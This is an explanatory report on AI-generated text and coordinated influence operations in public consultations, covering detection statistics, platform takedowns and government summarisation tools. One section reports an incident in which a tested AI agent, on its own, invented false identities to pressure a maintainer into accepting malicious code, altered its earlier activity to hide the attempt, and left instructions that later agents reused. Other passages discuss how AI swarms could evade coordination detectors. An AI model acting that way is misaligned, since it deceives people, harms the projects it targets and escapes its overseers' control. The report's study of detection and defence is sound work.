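Suvanto and colleagues found no text that disclosed any use of AI. The UK paragraph figure rose to 3.51% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year. The increase was about nine texts, so it could be chance, but the false-positive rate may also change over time. The 4.44% figure for 2023 is therefore weak evidence of AI use, but the 15.45% figure for 2026 is too high for such variation to explain.

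Liang and colleagues estimated that the AI share of text in United Nations press releases rose similarly, from 3.1% in early 2023 to 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024.

### Comments to federal agencies

Two measurements of regulatory comments gave very different results. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, a post that Claude wrote from the institute's data, covers 144 comments on telephone networks and satellite licensing, most of them from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations. Pangram classified 131 (91%) as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. In a filing by the satellite operator Embratel, the opening sections on the company's main concerns looked human, but several later sections on routine matters looked AI-written.

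Lambert (2026), in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes*, examined comments to the Department of Education on student aid, using a detector made by her employer, Originality.ai. It flagged 215 of the 707 comments that had at least 100 words, or 30%. Another 417 comments were too short to include. If none of those were AI-written, the flagged comments make up 19% of the whole docket.

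The result depends heavily on the detector's error rates, which Lambert does not give for these comments. If the detector has the 4% false-positive rate that Epoch AI measured and misses no AI text, the estimated AI-written share of the longer comments is about 28%. If it also misses 37% of AI comments, as it did with one model's passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, the estimate is 45%.

Lambert also notes that 84% of the flagged comments mentioned eligibility and suggests that the topics most important to the policy may be the most vulnerable to AI. That does not follow without the same figure for the unflagged comments. The flagged comments were also longer, at 250 words on average against 185, so they had more chances to include any given keyword.

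Neither result represents federal comments in general. The two groups of commenters were quite different, and so were the detectors. The institute also did not test dockets that attract mass campaigns, where it warns that AI flooding is more likely.

### What can throw the estimate off

An estimate goes wrong if the AI reference texts no longer resemble what people's chatbots write. In the invented example, "commendable" appeared in 2% of AI sentences. If newer models use it in only 1%, the estimate for a collection that is really 20% AI-written will be 9.5%. Liang and colleagues say the CFPB figures may have levelled off for this reason, because AI writing had become harder to recognise, or because adoption had stopped growing. To tell which, an analyst would have to generate new reference texts with current models and run the estimate again.

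Human writing changes too. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may pick up its vocabulary, and a new subject brings its own words. If the share of human sentences with "commendable" rose from 0.1% to 0.15%, the method would estimate an AI share of 2.6% in a collection with no AI text. This error is harder to correct because an agency can no longer assume that recent comments are human. It could ask volunteers to write comments under supervision, though people may write differently when watched.

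Results also depend on how much AI editing the method counts as AI writing. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar of human reviews, the estimate barely rose. When they had ChatGPT expand short outlines of human reviews into full reviews, the method counted nearly all of the text as AI-written. It would therefore treat a reviewer who read the paper closely and listed every criticism for ChatGPT to expand the same as one who had ChatGPT do everything. Detectors may be stricter than this method. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), earlier research found that they frequently classified human-written reviews as AI-written after a language model had polished them.

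### What a high share means

A high share of AI text does not prove deception or coordination. The AI-written 18% of complaint text could have come entirely from people with real disputes who wanted help describing them. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people had degrees, about 20% compared with 17%, which fits that explanation. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) found in an experiment that language models made public comments significantly easier to write for people at every level of education, but did not improve their understanding of the policy.

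A low share of machine-written text does not rule out manipulation of a consultation, since bulk submissions may contain no written text, as in the UK vaping consultation.

A sudden, one-sided rise within a single docket would be more informative. Suppose about 15% of the emails to an air-quality board are normally AI-written, but in the week before a vote the share jumps to 70% among opponents of a rule and stays at 15% among supporters. The general spread of chatbots should affect both sides. It seems to have done so in the parliamentary texts, where Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports no significant difference between parties. Changes in vocabulary or in the detector's accuracy should also affect both sides about equally. The extra 55 points would therefore suggest a cause specific to the opponents, most likely a campaign that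 supplied a writing tool.

Neither study of federal comments made this comparison. It needs enough emails in each group to give stable estimates, and staff should check that the groups are similar, since homeowners and professional advocates may use AI at different rates anyway. A lawful campaign whose supporters each read and approved an AI-written letter would produce the same jump, so the board would still have to contact the people named and find out who ran the tool.

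## Finding coordinated accounts and taking them down

A board that sees a one-sided jump in AI-written emails still has to find out who ran the tool, and a single email contains little evidence of that. Accounts on a social network or public forum leave more evidence because they post, vote and share links for weeks or months. The company that runs the site also records when each account signed up, which devices logged in and who paid for any ads. Platforms use these records to find accounts that secretly share an operator. Since 2024, AI companies have also looked for such operators among their own users.

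Most published cases concern elections or foreign propaganda, but some operations target ordinary policy decisions. Reports from 2026 describe campaigns about a Kenyan electricity tariff, American data centres and testimony to the United Nations.

### From a lead to a network of accounts

An investigation starts with a lead, such as a tip from another company or an account that resembles one the platform has removed. Investigators then look for other accounts that have something in common with the first.

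Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation with about 70 news sites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found the operation and traced it to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites' domains were registered from France within a ten-week period, and all the sites ran on the same hosting setup. On September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. More than 250 X accounts promoted the sites, most of which were accounts created in the same two months.

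Payment records and devices can also link accounts. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that posed as an Israeli think tank and paid for some of its ads in Guatemalan quetzales. An Iranian network used separate devices for each of its fake news brands, which would have prevented investigators from linking the brands through shared devices.

Researchers outside the platforms rarely have data on devices or payments, so they work from public behaviour. They compare every pair of accounts and link those that behave unusually alike. This method assumes that genuine users behave somewhat differently from one another, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) states explicitly.

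Suppose 1,000 accounts on a city's forum are debating whether to close a shopping street to cars, and an analyst records which links each account has posted. Two people who both link to the city's plan probably have nothing else in common, because half the forum has done the same. A shared link to an obscure blog is more telling. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior integrating evidence from multiple indicators*, therefore weight each link by

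ln(1 + *N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that posted the link. A link that 500 accounts posted gets a weight of 1.10, and a link that four accounts posted gets 5.53. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they share no links and 1 if they posted the same links in the same proportions.

Each person in the table posted three links, two of which the other person in the pair also posted. Everyone's third link is different, and 50 accounts posted each of these third links.

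| Pair | Links they share (accounts that posted each) | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | City plan (500), newspaper story (250) | 0.29 |
| Carla and Dev | City plan (500), obscure blog (4) | 0.77 |

For Carla and Dev, the calculation is (1.10² + 5.53²) / (1.10² + 5.53² + 3.04²). Both pairs share two links out of three, but the blog makes the second pair look much more closely connected.

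### Comparing the network with chance

Very active accounts can have a high similarity score without coordinating, because people who post hundreds of times will sooner or later share most of the popular links. Silva and colleagues estimate how much similarity to expect by chance by matching accounts to items at random, while keeping each account's number of posts and each item's popularity the same. They do this 100,000 times, using a sampling shortcut, and count how often a random pair with the same activity is at least as similar as the real pair. If the count is β, the real pair's p-value is (1 + β)/100,001.

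Data on a Cuban operation included two pairs of accounts that had used similar hashtags. Each pair had a similarity of about 0.74, so a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged both. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so chance was a poor explanation for its similarity. The more active pair had a p-value above 0.9, which means that most random pairs with the same activity would have been even more alike.

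Even very small p-values need care, because a forum contains so many pairs of accounts. Suppose the 1,000 accounts each post ten links, picked at random from 40 equally popular ones. Two accounts will share 2.5 links on average, and the probability that they share eight or more is about 1 in 43,000. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 12 pairs would share that many by chance. An analyst who published those 12 pairs as evidence of manipulation would be wrong about all of them. A group of six accounts in which all 15 pairs share at least eight links is much less likely to occur by chance.

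Many methods for finding coordinated accounts will return a group even when the accounts in it haven't coordinated. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) combined several kinds of similarity among 49,333 accounts and kept only the strongest 1 in 100,000 links, which left 542 accounts in 11 groups. A fixed cutoff like this would leave some accounts even in a dataset where nobody had coordinated. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from examining each group by hand, as the researchers then did.

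Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested this problem on 26 known operations. Their search methods nearly always returned a group whose members acted together significantly more than chance would predict, even when the group was not the operation. They also worked out how strong the traces of coordination must be for any method to find them. They score each pair of accounts as −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the pair's p-value, so that independent pairs average zero. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, no test is reliable if the group's average score is below roughly

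√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)).

Among 10,000 accounts, this minimum is about 1.24 for a group of ten and 0.47 for a group of 50. These scores correspond to typical p-values of about 0.11 and 0.23, neither of which would arouse suspicion in a single pair. A large operation can therefore be detectable even if no two of its accounts look much alike, while the accounts in a small one must be more alike to be detected. Combining several kinds of behaviour lowers the minimum, and four independent and equally informative signals, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, halve it.

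Results on real operations vary widely. Silva and colleagues ranked accounts from nine operations on Twitter, now X, alongside ordinary accounts that posted about similar topics. Their best method averaged an AUROC of about 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5). It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but 0.34 on an Iranian operation, where it tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

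They also had to exclude accounts with too little activity to compare, which removed about half of the operations' 9,822 accounts and over 95% of ordinary accounts. On a consultation site where most people vote on a few statements and leave, nearly everyone would fall below that minimum.

### When a genuine campaign looks coordinated

Suppose the six accounts that share so many links belong to volunteers for a local cycling group. On Tuesday evening the group's newsletter listed ten links, and within an hour all six volunteers had posted at least eight of them. A test against chance would correctly show that the accounts did not act independently, even though nobody has deceived anyone.

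A better definition of chance solves part of the problem. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions. One replaces each post's time with one drawn at random from the times at which any account posted the same item. If half the forum shared the city's plan within minutes of its release, two accounts that did so no longer look suspicious. The choice of definition changed the conclusions for most of the behaviours they studied. But none of the four would clear the cyclists if nobody else had posted the newsletter's links that evening. *Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025), which looked for coordination on TikTok during an election, acknowledges that its method probably picks up a good deal of uncoordinated behaviour.

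To separate the cyclists from an operator with six false accounts, an investigator has to look at other evidence:

| Evidence | Six volunteers | One operator |
|---|---|---|
| Links and times | Same links within an hour | Same links within an hour |
| Sign-up dates | Spread over several years | Often within days or weeks |
| Logins | Their own phones and computers | Often a few shared devices or servers |
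| Other activity | School meals, bin collections, a lost cat | Often very little, or all on one subject |
| Contact outside the forum | They can be phoned, and can name the group | The named people don't exist or know nothing about it |

No row in the table is conclusive. A couple may share a laptop, new residents may all join when the debate starts, and an operator can buy old accounts. The TikTok researchers found clusters of accounts whose names began with the same word, or with a woman's name followed by numbers, and some accounts that were active only during the election. Each of these patterns is a good reason to investigate an account further, but not enough to justify deleting it.

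Meta removes networks for coordinated inauthentic behaviour when their operators work together and use false identities to mislead people about who they are. It says it judges "behavior, not content", whether the operators are foreign or domestic. Meta can therefore remove a network even if everything it posts is true. One Russian operation in the report promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. A false rumour that neighbours spread under their own names would not break this rule, although it might break others.

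Removing accounts for using false identities, rather than for what they argue, protects people who happen to agree with an operation. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The accounts linked to legitimate news stories, and many real Americans have the same complaint. A platform that removed posts for making that argument would silence far more residents than operatives.

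The rule depends on false identities, however, so it would probably not cover a campaign that paid real people to post under their own names and kept the sponsor secret. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a message. A regulator reading the posts from such a campaign would still be misled about who was behind them.

### Removal and return

Once investigators are satisfied, the platform removes the accounts, pages and ads together, since any that remain could help the operator rebuild, and then watches for attempts to return. Meta also publishes technical details, such as web domains, on the code-sharing site GitHub so that other companies can search for the same operators.

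Operators often return. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, suddenly stopped its daily activity on Meta's platforms in late January 2026. It resumed in March with a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. The organisations behind it had also started several smaller campaigns with different tactics. Meta judges that removals make such campaigns harder to run but do not necessarily end them.

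If a public body such as a council has already read the posts or counted the votes, deleting the accounts changes nothing unless the platform tells it which accounts they were. A council that runs its own forum can recount without them if it has kept the records.

### What AI companies can see

A social network usually discovers an operation after it has begun to post, but an AI company may see the instructions that produced the posts. In the Kenyan case, a user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous grassroots comments. Many of them praised a minister for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Someone who read one of those tweets could not have known that it was part of a set, but the intention was explicit in the prompt. The user also used the same template for retail brands, which suggests a marketing business with political clients.

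Prompts can reveal who an operator is pretending to be. The people running the data centre campaign wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked it for comments in English that would seem to come from Americans. They also uploaded work reports for editing, including one on how to run believable Facebook accounts and avoid detection. From these, OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private company working for provincial governments in China.

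Anthropic's most relevant case for institutional decisions involved testimony rather than social media. Anthropic linked an account with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. UN experts had criticised the Emirates' role in Sudan's war. The user had Claude write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation, and told it not to mention the Emirates in either speech. The council would have heard the speeches as the words of independent local witnesses. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the testimony was delivered. In its summary of trends, it refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in the case study it says it can't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

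AI companies can see an operation being prepared on their service, but they can't directly see what happens once the text leaves it, so they rely on public posts and on other companies. Each company also sees only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that an operation may use different AI models at different stages. An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves no prompts for a company to review.

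Companies fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan user after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Meta also found the fake Israeli think tank through information from OpenAI.

### Four operations from the 2026 reports

| Operation | Size | Known audience | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-for-hire network, Israel | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts | About 248,000 Instagram followers and 32,500 Page followers | Meta's investigation of suspected activity in the region |
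| International Burke Institute, Russia | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts, plus an unstated number of ChatGPT accounts | About 200 followers each for the Pages and Instagram accounts; generally 10,000 to 20,000 for each Telegram channel | OpenAI's investigation of AI-written posts, then a tip to Meta |
| LKM Company, France | About 70 news sites, 70 matching X accounts and over 250 commenting accounts | Little sign of real readers for at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic's continuing investigations |
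| Political posts, Kenya | One user, who produced posts in batches of 50 | No sign that it reached real people | OpenAI's tip to Anthropic |

The Israeli network worked for several clients, according to Meta, and posted in local Facebook groups as well as on its own pages. In a system they called "Mother-Child", its operators connected a commercial AI service to clusters of automated accounts, which wrote comments to suit each post and made the main accounts look popular. Meta's audience figures are hard to interpret because they count accounts that followed the network, and some of those may have been the network's own.

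The International Burke Institute was smaller but more elaborate. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a website that claimed famous scholars as its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that promoted the site. Few people followed it on Facebook or Instagram, but an institute like this could do more harm by sending a report to a review panel, which might cite it without checking.

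Another Russian campaign in Meta's report imitated public consultation. It ran surveys in Moldova under the name of an invented research institute, often with leading questions, and then advertised the answers as reliable statistics. The 144 accounts, Pages and groups behind this and related efforts in other countries had fewer than 10,000 followers in total.

OpenAI and Anthropic rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One is activity confined to one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. The Kenyan posts and the data centre campaign were in Category One, LKM's sites in Category Two, and the Burke Institute at the lower end of Category Three. The scale measures how far content travelled, so a high rating would not prove that anyone changed their mind, and content with a low rating could still have influenced a single official.

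### What the reports leave out

These reports describe only the operations that the companies found and chose to disclose. They rarely say how many accounts investigators cleared or how many they removed by mistake. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can calculate a false-positive rate, and a cycling group that loses its accounts cannot tell how unusual its case is.

The reports also vary in how much evidence they give. An entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that the company closed 110 Chile-linked YouTube channels that had criticised one candidate in Colombia's presidential election and supported another. It doesn't describe the channels' audience or explain how Google connected them. Meta and OpenAI describe their cases in more detail, but readers still have to trust their accounts of the device records and prompts that identify the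 operators.

Companies may also have an interest in the subject. OpenAI depends on data centres, and its report presents the Chinese campaign as an attack on American technological leadership. But the company also says that most of the posts got little or no engagement, and that the operators were exploiting concerns people already had. It would be a misuse of the report to cite it to dismiss residents at a planning hearing as controlled by China.

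Meta now publishes threat reports less often. Its list of them, last updated in May (Meta, 2026), shows quarterly reports up to the first quarter of 2025. The next came out only in December and covered two quarters, and Meta then switched to half-yearly reports. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions the same change for its figures on government requests for user data. An eight-week consultation could open and close between two threat reports. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to publish more about influence operations. Anthropic's first threat report, in March 2025, covered one commercial network, while its September 2026 report covers nine cases.

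Outside researchers depend on the data that platforms release. The TikTok study could not test some useful kinds of similarity because the company's research interface did not provide the necessary data. Silva and colleagues used labelled datasets of accounts that a platform had already attributed to an operation. Tests on these datasets can show whether a method finds the kinds of operation that platforms catch, but not whether it would find the kinds they miss.

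### Accounts that vary their wording and behaviour

All of these methods depend on accounts having something in common. A language model can give each account its own voice, interests and daily routine, which removes much of the similarity that investigators used to rely on.

An early example was fox8, a network of 1,140 AI-driven accounts on Twitter that researchers described in 2023. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), the accounts could look normal individually, but they posted and interacted in very similar ways. The study also measured how much each account's content changed over time. Many of the bots changed theirs more than people usually do, which could help identify them. The method found smaller differences between ordinary accounts and those in some other operations, in Venezuela and Uganda. Such campaigns sometimes employ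 real people, according to the study.

Detectors that examine accounts one by one seem more likely to fail. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, BotSim, in which bot detectors trained on older data became less accurate against a simulated botnet run by a language model. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues from its simulations that each message from a group of AI agents can look organic, and that their influence shows only in how opinion shifts overall. On a real forum, though, good arguments also shift opinion, so a shift alone doesn't prove coordination.

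Meta is more optimistic about finding these networks. Every coordinated network in its August 2026 report used generative AI in some way, and the company says it still found them through behaviour, technical clues and links between accounts. This is good evidence that AI-written text does not by itself hide an operation, but weaker evidence that detection methods are keeping up, because a network that left no such traces would not be in the report. Meta also says it has not yet seen criminals and propagandists make extensive use of AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

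*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how swarms of AI agents could cooperate, imitate human social behaviour and adapt as they go. It calls this an emerging threat whose eventual impact is not settled. Parts of the idea are already in use. In 2025, Anthropic reported on a commercial operation that used Claude to write posts and decide when each bot account should comment, like or share.

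On a forum like Polis, a swarm of 50 agents could write in 50 styles, log on at different hours and disagree about everything else, but they would still need to vote the same way on the statement they were trying to influence. Real supporters would do that too, so agreement on one statement doesn't prove that accounts are coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues calculate that investigators could in principle still detect a large group from many faint similarities, but not if the agents acted as independently as real people. In that case, the forum's organisers would have to rely on sign-up and device records, or require proof that each participant is a real person.

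### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an unusually realistic test of whether people notice AI accounts in debates on Reddit's r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Ho (2025) put the forum's membership at 3.8 million. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team posted AI-written replies from dozens of accounts without telling anyone, as Willison recounts in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. A researcher reviewed each comment before it was posted, so the system was not fully automatic.

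The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments. The most successful version tailored its arguments to the person it was answering and had a success rate of 18%. Some of the accounts claimed personal experience under invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among them.

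Nobody in the forum reported the accounts, according to Dataconomy. The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who disclosed it afterwards as planned. The moderators then told members in late April 2025. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", banned the accounts and issued what 404 Media described as "formal legal demands" against the researchers. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

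The experiment is strong evidence that attentive, argumentative people can talk to AI accounts for months without realising it, but it is a weaker test of network methods. The team posted about 15 comments a day across all its accounts, less than one per account. The accounts answered different people on different subjects and had no single cause to promote, so there was little for a similarity network to find. By contrast, an operator who wanted to sway one council vote would have to concentrate the accounts on one debate. Forum members also couldn't see login records, which might have connected the accounts to one team.

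### An AI agent that invented its own supporters

In July 2026, an AI agent created false identities to influence a decision without being told to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given several models a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The code needed a maintainer's approval, so the agent researched the people who ran the project, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

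The test conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Only ten of the 122 runs involved actions of this kind against real people or organisations, and AISI is not certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The incident nonetheless complicates the search for an operator. Investigators normally try to trace false accounts to a person who wanted the result, but here the testers had asked for something else and did not know the accounts existed. The agent also posted public offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Accounts could therefore act together without anyone planning it.

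AISI discovered the activity when its security team saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The maintainer didn't have that information, but could read the code and rejected it. Officials can often check a technical claim in the same way, by examining the claim itself regardless of who sent it, but they can't do this when false accounts say only that they are residents and support the plan.

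## Influence through tools that summarise, facilitate and draft

Officials with 20,000 comments to read increasingly rely on an AI tool's summary, and they cannot check claims in comments they have not read. The summary can mislead them about public opinion even when every commenter is real. Whoever chooses the tool's categories, writes its instructions or edits its output has some control over what officials learn, and hiding those choices from them is covert AI influence. A tool can also skew the summary by accident, and the finished briefing would look the same in either case.

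### From the comment to the briefing

Suppose a council wants to ban delivery vans from a market street before 10 a.m. A trader writes that the ban would cost her two hours' sales a day. She adds that the council counted the vans on a Monday, when the market is closed. Her letter could lose some of its content at any of four stages:

| Stage | What the tool does | What could happen to her letter |
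|---|---|---|
| Intake | Extracts the text and merges near-duplicates | Her scan is unreadable, or the tool treats the letter as a copy of a campaign letter with the same opening |
| Sorting | Assigns a position and one or more themes | It files the letter under "cost to business", because no theme covers errors in the evidence |
| Summary | Condenses each theme | "Some traders raised concerns about deliveries" |
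| Briefing | Drafts options for the councillors | "Respondents asked for flexibility on deliveries" |

The briefing contains no invented claims, so it would pass a check for fabrication. But the councillors never learn about the van count, the one point in her letter that might have changed their minds.

Losses at the first stage can be large. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments to US agencies but could extract usable content from only about 71% of them, partly because some PDFs were unreadable. An agency with the original files may do better, but it should count what its own software drops.

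### Government use

At least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) describes both tools and reports former officials' warning that courts could overturn rules made with AI help.

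The CDC began work on its tool in July 2023, for comments on a foreign quarantine rule. According to HHS's *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the health department's public list of AI uses, staff chose generative AI because a classifier trained on one rule might not work on the next. The entry classifies the tool as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, and lists the documentation of its training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable. HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling*, which covers an older CDC tool that sorts comments by topic, records that staff still review every comment by hand. Reviewing every comment protects commenters much better than a spot check, but gives up much of the time saved.

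The Department of Transportation also plans to have Google's Gemini write regulations. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) quotes the department's general counsel: "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." Skerry's organisation, Public Citizen, opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Undark (2026) reports that the department has already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. A draft can influence a decision before anyone comments on it, because staff who edit a finished text may not think of the options it left out.

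The UK government built its own tool, Consult, and has published more about its performance. Consult produces a long list of themes from all the answers to a question, then condenses it. Officials approve the shorter list, and a language model assigns themes to each answer. For a review of the water industry, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

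According to the same announcement, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it could match either of two groups, while each group could match only the other. F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They account for both wrongly added and missed themes, and 1 means perfect agreement. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other. On this evidence, Consult sorts answers about as consistently as people do.

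### Themes that the tool misses

Sorting answers into an approved list is easier than noticing that the list is incomplete. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that the tool's developers ran on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked every assignment and left 60% of the responses unchanged. They saw the tool's answer before giving their own and took a median of 23 seconds per response, so some may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves.

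Consult used the label "Other", for a reason outside the list, 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where the officials added it, they removed the label "No Reason Given", so the tool had treated people who gave an unexpected reason as though they had given none. The trader's point about the van count could easily disappear this way. Officials sometimes used "Other" to record a negative tone or because they had overlooked an existing theme. But they later said that most of the missing themes had been on the original long list, which suggests that the tool dropped them when it condensed that list.

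Makinson and colleagues conclude, broadly correctly, that the officials' corrections had little effect on the ranking of themes. On the question they use as an illustration, however, the corrections changed which theme came first. Consult counted theme A 318 times and theme B 277 times. After the corrections, B led by 329 to 250, so a briefing that named only the most common reason would have named B instead of A.

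Officials may soon check less of Consult's work. The UK government has said it will use the tool on major consultations without anyone reviewing every response, although officials will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. English councils that tried a similar tool on local plan consultations found it worked best with quality checks, according to MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

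### Canada's consultation on AI

Canada's government used AI to analyse 64,600 responses about its national AI strategy from 11,383 people, with staff reviewing the work at several stages. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) lists the models as Cohere Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examines two of the official summaries, each six sentences long, one on education and skills and the other on safety and public trust.

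Mahajan converted every response and every summary sentence into a vector, then scored each participant by how similar their response was to the most similar summary sentence. Mahajan counted participants as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average. They made up 16.9% of the 2,496 people in the education analysis and 15.3% of the 2,757 in the trust analysis.

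These percentages say little about the quality of the summaries. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of scores lie more than one standard deviation below the average, however good or bad the summary is. The differences between groups are more informative:

| Group of similar responses | People | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Education: critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education: opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
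| Education: scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education: workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust: distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust: trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust: building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

The pattern of excluding critics is strong, and Mahajan calls it unambiguous, but it has exceptions. The education summary covered one sceptical group almost completely, and the trust summary covered only half of a group that wanted transparency and regulation. Short responses and responses unlike others in their group also scored lower.

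Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen responses would on average have represented participants about 8% to 9% better than either official summary. This may overstate the summaries' shortcomings, because people answering a questionnaire write somewhat alike, and a similarity score may reward that shared style as well as shared opinions. It would be fairer to rewrite the six responses in the style of a government report before scoring them.

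*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions and also found that their summaries underrepresented minority positions, and that they were sensitive to the order of the opinions. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that partisan bias came mainly from leaving speakers out rather than misrepresenting them. Checking only whether a summary's sentences are true would miss these omissions.

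### Whether models treat commenters equally

A model may also summarise the same argument differently depending on who appears to have made it. In *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal*, Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 182 real comments on two environmental proposals. They removed clues about each writer's identity, then added a name and a job at the beginning and repeated the name at the end. The 16 names were chosen to suggest different races and genders, and the two jobs were financial analyst and street vendor. Eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta produced more than 106,000 summaries.

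Only the commenter's job made a consistent difference to the summaries. When a comment seemed to come from a street vendor, the summary was about 1% less similar in meaning to the original and 0.7 school grades simpler. The difference in meaning appeared in all eight models, and was largest for Anthropic's (about 1.3%) and smallest for Google's (about 0.9%). Gender had no detectable effect. Race had no consistent effect, although the study used only four names for each racial group.

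A 1% difference would hardly matter for one comment, but the differences do not cancel out across a docket because they all disadvantage the same people. Part of the difference could come from summaries that mention the job, since "financial analyst" is probably closer to the language of regulation than "street vendor". A few cases were much worse than the average. One model summarised a comment in detail when it had no name attached, but when the same comment was attributed to a street vendor, the model wrote only that "No further substantive feedback was provided".

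Kim and colleagues found that adding two or three spelling and grammar mistakes per 100 words made almost no difference, which is reassuring for people who write in a second language. With so few errors, the result may not apply to comments that are hard to follow. Computer Weekly reports that the developers of a UK transport consultation tool thought language models might do worse on poor English or slang.

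*DOCKET* tested something different, namely what happens when someone asks a model how a proposed rule should change. An official might do this to anticipate objections before a consultation, or instead of holding one. Spangher and colleagues gave five models the proposals from 558 past rulemakings and compared their suggestions with 43,371 claims that people had actually made. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human one. The models covered most human topics but made different points about them, and they were much milder:

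| Share of claims that | Human commenters | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend modifying the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Oppose the proposal | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Make a procedural argument | 15.7% | 60.3% |
| Draw on personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |

An official who relied on GPT-5 mini would therefore expect far less opposition than the public would express.

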